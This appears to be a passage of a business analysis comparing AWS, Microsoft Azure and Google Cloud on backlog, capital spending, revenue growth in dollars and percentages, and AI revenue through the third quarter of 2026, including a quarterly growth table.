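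Those contracts make up a large part of Microsoft's backlog. The backlog grew by 84% in the year to June, from about $368 billion to about $678 billion, but by only 25% without OpenAI. Even if none of the earlier total was OpenAI's, other customers' share had grown to no more than $461 billion. That leaves at least $217 billion for OpenAI, or 32% of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic together made up an estimated 43% of Amazon's backlog in September.

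#### Capital spending

In July Microsoft lowered its 2026 capital spending forecast from $190 billion to $175 billion, but it did not plan to build less. It had raised its estimate of how long its data centres and offices would last from 15 years to 25. Under US rules, a lease that lasts for most of a building's useful life usually counts as a finance lease, which Microsoft includes in capital spending. A 15-year lease used to cover a building's whole estimated life but now covers only 60% of it. More of Microsoft's future leases will therefore be operating leases, which it excludes from capital spending.

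Amazon's $75.9 billion is a different measure because it counts cash paid for property and equipment, including warehouses. In the second quarter, Microsoft's cash payments were $35.8 billion, below its headline figure of $41 billion. The figures still support a broad ranking, with Amazon spending the most in the third quarter by a wide margin. Its $220 billion plan for the year is also the largest of the three. By July, Alphabet had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

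Microsoft has found its spending easier to afford. It had positive free cash flow of $19.6 billion in the second quarter and expected to stay positive through June 2027. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Microsoft's executives still face the same questions as Jassy. On the April call, Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, told them that capital spending was growing so much faster than revenue that there was "a bit of a disconnect that makes investors a bit nervous". Hood replied that two-thirds of the money went on equipment that earns revenue soon after installation, and that the pattern reminded her of Microsoft's earlier move into the cloud. Like Jassy, she said that AI margins were better than cloud margins had been at the same stage.

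### Jassy's argument about size

In October 2025, when AWS was growing by 20% and both rivals were growing much faster, Jassy again argued that comparing percentages makes smaller businesses look better. His arithmetic is right, because AWS could have grown by 47% and added as much revenue as Google Cloud did by growing 103% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

So a fair test of Jassy's argument is to look at how many dollars of revenue each company added. The next table compares each quarter's revenue with the same quarter a year earlier, with the growth rate in brackets.

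| Quarter | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $5.6 billion (20%) | $6.4 billion (40%) | $3.8 billion (34%) |
| Q1 2026 | $8.3 billion (28%) | $7.8 billion (40%) | $7.7 billion (63%) |
| Q2 2026 | $11.3 billion (37%) | $9.0 billion (43%) | $11.2 billion (82%) |
| Q3 2026 | $13.0 billion (39%) | $10.8 billion (48%) | $15.5 billion (103%) |

Some of the Azure amounts are estimates. Azure's revenue of $33.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 48% from a year earlier, implies revenue of $22.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The estimates for the first two quarters of 2026 assume steady growth between those two amounts. On that basis, Azure's revenue was about $104 billion in the year to June 2026, which is consistent with Microsoft's statement that it had passed $100 billion.

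When Jassy made the argument in October 2025, it worked against Google Cloud but not against Azure. Azure was adding more revenue than AWS from a smaller base. Investors could not easily see this at the time because Microsoft wasn't publishing Azure's quarterly revenue. (Microsoft also reorganised its reporting in 2026, so the older Azure figure may not cover exactly the same products.)

By the first quarter of 2026, when Amazon disclosed the $15 billion, the argument held against both rivals, though rounding and the Azure estimate could explain the small gaps. AWS then added clearly more dollars than Azure. Google Cloud matched AWS's increase in the second quarter and added $2.5 billion more than AWS in the third.

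Hardware sales could explain that difference. If Google Cloud made more than $2.5 billion from TPU system sales in the third quarter, and little or nothing from them a year earlier, the rest of its business added less revenue than AWS did. Excluding $3 billion of these sales, for example, would reduce Google Cloud's growth from 103% to about 83%. Google Cloud would still have added almost as much revenue as AWS, despite being less than half AWS's size a year earlier, so AWS's size can't fully explain its slower growth.

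### Did AWS fall behind in AI?

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argued in March 2023 that the custom hardware behind AWS's lead in ordinary computing would not give it the same advantage in AI. Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley raised the same worry with Jassy in July 2025, describing it as a view held on Wall Street.

The revenue figures support them for that period. Microsoft had an AI run rate of $13 billion by the end of 2024, while Amazon described its own only as "multibillion". AWS's AI run rate did not pass $15 billion until early 2026. AWS also grew more slowly than both competitors in every quarter in the table.

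Anthropic's minimum yearly commitment to Google is about one and a half times its commitment to Amazon, although Amazon was one of its earliest large investors. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Anthropic has also promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, or about $7 billion a year.

A shortage of capacity is a weak excuse for AWS growing more slowly than Azure. Microsoft added about one gigawatt of capacity in each of the first two quarters of 2026, close to AWS's average quarterly pace in 2025. Hood said in April that Microsoft would also be short of capacity through at least 2026.

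The main evidence that AWS has not fallen behind comes from after the summer of 2025. By that September, SemiAnalysis had changed its view and forecast that Anthropic's use of Trainium would push AWS's growth above 20% by the end of the year. AWS grew 24% in the fourth quarter, and its growth has accelerated every quarter since. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management saw the $15 billion figure as validation of AWS's strategy.

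AWS's AI revenue also appears to have grown faster than Microsoft's in the spring. AWS's run rate rose 67% between the first and second quarters, while Microsoft's annual growth rate of 123% works out at about 22% a quarter. If Microsoft kept to that pace, its AI business went from about 2.5 times the size of AWS's to 1.8 times in three months. It may have grown faster than that, though, because OpenAI's payments were rising quickly.

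AWS also still has a slightly higher operating margin than Google Cloud. In the third quarter, the margin was 39% for AWS and 36% for Google Cloud, which had operating income of $11.12 billion. The gap has narrowed from about 11 percentage points to about 3 in a year.

On Microsoft's October call, Nadella suggested another basis for comparison, the range of a company's customers. He said that selling to companies of every kind takes a decade, whereas having "like four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" could produce a few quarters of growth but was "not a business". Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, interpreted this as criticism of competitors that depend on a handful of AI start-ups.

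By that standard, Azure looks weaker than AWS. The $10 billion that Microsoft received from OpenAI in the third quarter equals 30% of Azure's revenue, although the true share is lower because some of the money was revenue sharing. In the second quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic together supplied an estimated 5% to 9% of AWS's revenue. In Microsoft's favor, nearly 90% of Microsoft Cloud's revenue in the year to June came from outside the companies that develop the most advanced models, but Microsoft Cloud's revenue includes Microsoft 365 subscriptions.

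On this evidence, AWS fell behind Microsoft in AI revenue between 2023 and 2025 and was probably still behind in late 2026. Much of the gap comes from Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. In total cloud revenue, AWS has been adding more than Azure since the start of 2026. Google Cloud is now the stronger challenger on growth, but Google hasn't disclosed its total AI revenue, so investors can't tell whether it has also passed AWS in AI.
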